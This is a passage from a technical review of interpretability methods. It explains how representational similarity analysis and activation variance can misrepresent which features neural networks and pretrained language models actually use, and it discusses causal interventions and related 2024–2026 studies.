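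The dominant feature can change between the encoder and the decoder. For strings of nested brackets, maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, while the type of the first bracket explained the most just before the output. For English sentences, sentence structure dominated the encoder and the identity of particular nouns dominated the decoder. Near the output, features with many possible answers, such as which noun is the subject, explained more of the variance than features with two, such as singular or plural. A feature's large share of the variance in a late layer may therefore partly reflect its number of possible answers.

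Networks sometimes represent a harder feature more strongly than a simpler one. Some image networks did this with shape and colour, representing shape more strongly although they learned it more slowly. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, some networks without attention also came to represent the hard feature slightly more strongly. Dropout made little difference to the transformers.

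### How RSA misjudges two networks

Suppose both features take the values +1 and −1. Network A stores the easy feature multiplied by three in one coordinate and the hard feature in another. Network B stores only the easy feature, also multiplied by three, and network C stores only the hard feature. The four possible combinations of feature values give four inputs, which form six pairs. Each row of this table of squared distances covers two of those pairs.

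| The two inputs differ in | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The easy feature | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| The hard feature | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both features | 40 | 36 | 4 |

RSA correlates these distances across the six pairs, giving 0.99 for A and B and −0.41 for A and C. With many balanced inputs, the figures would be 0.99 and 0.11. By this measure, A and B are almost identical, even though B cannot do half of A's task.

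RSA can also make networks look different when they compute the same thing. A fourth network could store the easy feature at strength 1 and the hard feature at strength 3. It could output both features as accurately as A, but the distances between its activations would correlate with A's at −0.32, or at 0.22 with many inputs.

The two methods for computing whether exactly one of *X* and *Y* is 1 give an even more extreme result. Both put the same distance between the inputs in four of the six pairs. In the first method, the squared distance is 2 between 00 and 11 and 0 between 01 and 10, and in the second these values are swapped. The correlation between the two methods' squared distances is therefore exactly −1, although their outputs are identical.

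Both errors occur in trained networks. *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that networks trained on an easy and a hard feature look most like networks that use only the easy one. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. The results were much the same with cosine distances or rank correlations.

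*Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that RSA also responds to duplicated coordinates. Nine copies of a coordinate change squared distances as much as tripling its value, even if the copies add nothing to what the network can compute. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA depends only on the activations, so it can equal 1 for two systems that differ in other ways.

The same problem could affect comparisons of language models. *Representation biases* raises the possibility that different systems agree mainly because the easiest features dominate all of them. Agreement between corresponding layers, like that found by Wolfram and Schein, would then be weak evidence about the harder features that the models compute.

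### Causal tests and balanced inputs

Changing a network's activations and watching the output tests directly whether the network uses a feature. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the predicted activations with a feature present and absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Doing this for the easy feature could reverse every answer about it without changing any about the hard one. The same method worked for the hard feature, except that an extremely large change also affected answers about the easy one.

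Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change than reversing the easy ones. In Network A, the easy coordinate is ±3 and the hard coordinate is ±1, so a push must exceed 3 to change the sign of the easy coordinate but only 1 to change the sign of the hard one. Three reasonable measures of importance therefore rank the two features differently. The easy feature has more variance, the hard feature is more sensitive to a push of fixed size, and deleting either one leaves the network guessing at the corresponding answer.

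Researchers still have to choose a direction before running a causal test, and they often find candidates by looking for strong responses. For example, ablating neurons chosen for their response to a word sense cannot reveal neurons that contribute through weaker signals. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm another that normally affects the same output, making the first look like the only cause.

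The features in these experiments were already balanced and independent, so balancing the inputs does not solve the problem by itself. Researchers who know which feature to look for can reveal it, even if it is weakly represented, by comparing only inputs with the same value of the easy feature. All the remaining distances in network A then come from the hard feature, and its RSA with network C rises to 1.

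Balancing the training data can change the activations. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on facts such as people's birthplaces, stated in two artificial languages. Some cities were more common in one language, so knowing the language helped the models guess the city. The researchers then added facts that either evened out or increased these differences. Models trained on the less balanced data were consistently worse at recalling a fact in a language they had not seen it in, and their activations grouped more by language.

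### When variance is informative

For these transformers, Blum and colleagues divided the similarity of activations across languages by the similarity within a language. Across training runs, this ratio correlated at 0.97 with the accuracy of recall across languages. The ratio is therefore a useful predictor of recall, but the correlation does not show that similar activations caused better recall, because differences in the amount of translated training data affected both.

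Lampinen and colleagues also accept that differences in variance have consequences. They trained new classifiers on their networks' activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A similar bias could arise inside a deep network, where later layers learn from the activations of earlier ones.

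Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, identify a condition under which the activations must reflect the task. They study networks with two linear layers, which compute **W**₂**W**₁**x** from an input **x**. Multiplying **W**₁ by an invertible matrix **Q** and **W**₂ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged:

$$(\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{Q}^{-1})(\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{W}_1)\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}$$

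The hidden activations do change, and in one example they were arranged in the shape of an elephant. This freedom to rearrange them largely disappears if the network has to tolerate small random errors in its weights.

A single coordinate shows why. Suppose the first layer multiplies a feature by *c* and the second divides it by *c*. If each weight has a random error with variance σ², the output error has a variance of about σ²(*c*² + 1/*c*²) for a feature of variance 1. This is 2σ² for *c* = 1, but about 9σ² for *c* = 3. Requiring the network to tolerate errors in its weights therefore favours a particular scale for each feature. Braun and colleagues show that requiring it to tolerate noisy inputs or to generalize well does not.

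Their exact results cover only linear networks, which cannot compute Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature, but simulations of nonlinear networks followed the same principles. If training makes language models robust to errors in their weights, a feature's variance should provide some information about the task, even if it does not measure the feature's importance.

### Evidence from pretrained language models

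Evidence from pretrained models is less direct, because we don't know in advance which of their features are equally important. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used a task in which a model completes a sentence with the correct name. The ten sparse autoencoder features with the largest activations explained 84% of the variance at the final position, while the ten most selective for names explained only 21%. Information about the names therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the variance, unless other features also contain it. The comparison does not show how much each group contributes to the answer, because a feature can be selective for names without the model using it.

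*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) kept only the eight strongest directions of GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8. This preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441, so the discarded 5% matters. However, much of the retained variance may come from massive activations, since two directions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Repeating the test without the first token would show how far the result applies to ordinary tokens.

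Salfati also found that a small push in any direction changed the output by about the same amount. Salfati defines importance as variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to such a push, so if sensitivity is uniform, importance is exactly as concentrated as variance. The compression result is therefore better evidence for the gap than this calculation, from which Salfati concludes that importance is spread broadly.

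Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared how many autoencoder features are active in Gemma-2-2B with how many noticeably affect its output. From the smallest autoencoder to the largest, the number of active features grew 15.6 times, but the number with an estimated effect above a fixed threshold grew only 4.35 times. This may be partly because a larger autoencoder splits one influential feature into several weaker ones, each below the threshold.

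Complex features may also be harder to isolate in larger models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which score language models' answers. In one of them, a classifier could identify a length bias almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996), but removing a single direction reduced its performance to near chance (0.509). Removing one direction did not consistently have this effect for more complex biases, which may occupy several directions, as the hard features in the small networks did.

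*From Stories to Features* (2026) limits the conclusion that a feature's variance does not match how much the network uses it. The paper measured how much MLPs amplify or shrink activations along roughly 1,000 directions. Activations generally shrank less along directions with more variance, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.88. In the middle layers, MLPs preserved directions for concepts about as well as other directions with similar variance. Variance therefore helps predict what the next layers preserve, but this association does not establish that they preserve a direction because of its variance.

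Simple features do not dominate every layer of a pretrained model either. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) had models write 20 programs in each of several programming languages, then divided the variance in activations between the function a program computes and its language. The language is visible in almost every line, while recognizing the function requires combining information from much of the program. The function accounted for more of the variance than the language in the middle layers, but less in the early and late layers. Programs for the same function may also share names and numbers across languages, so part of the function's share could come from those rather than from the computation itself.
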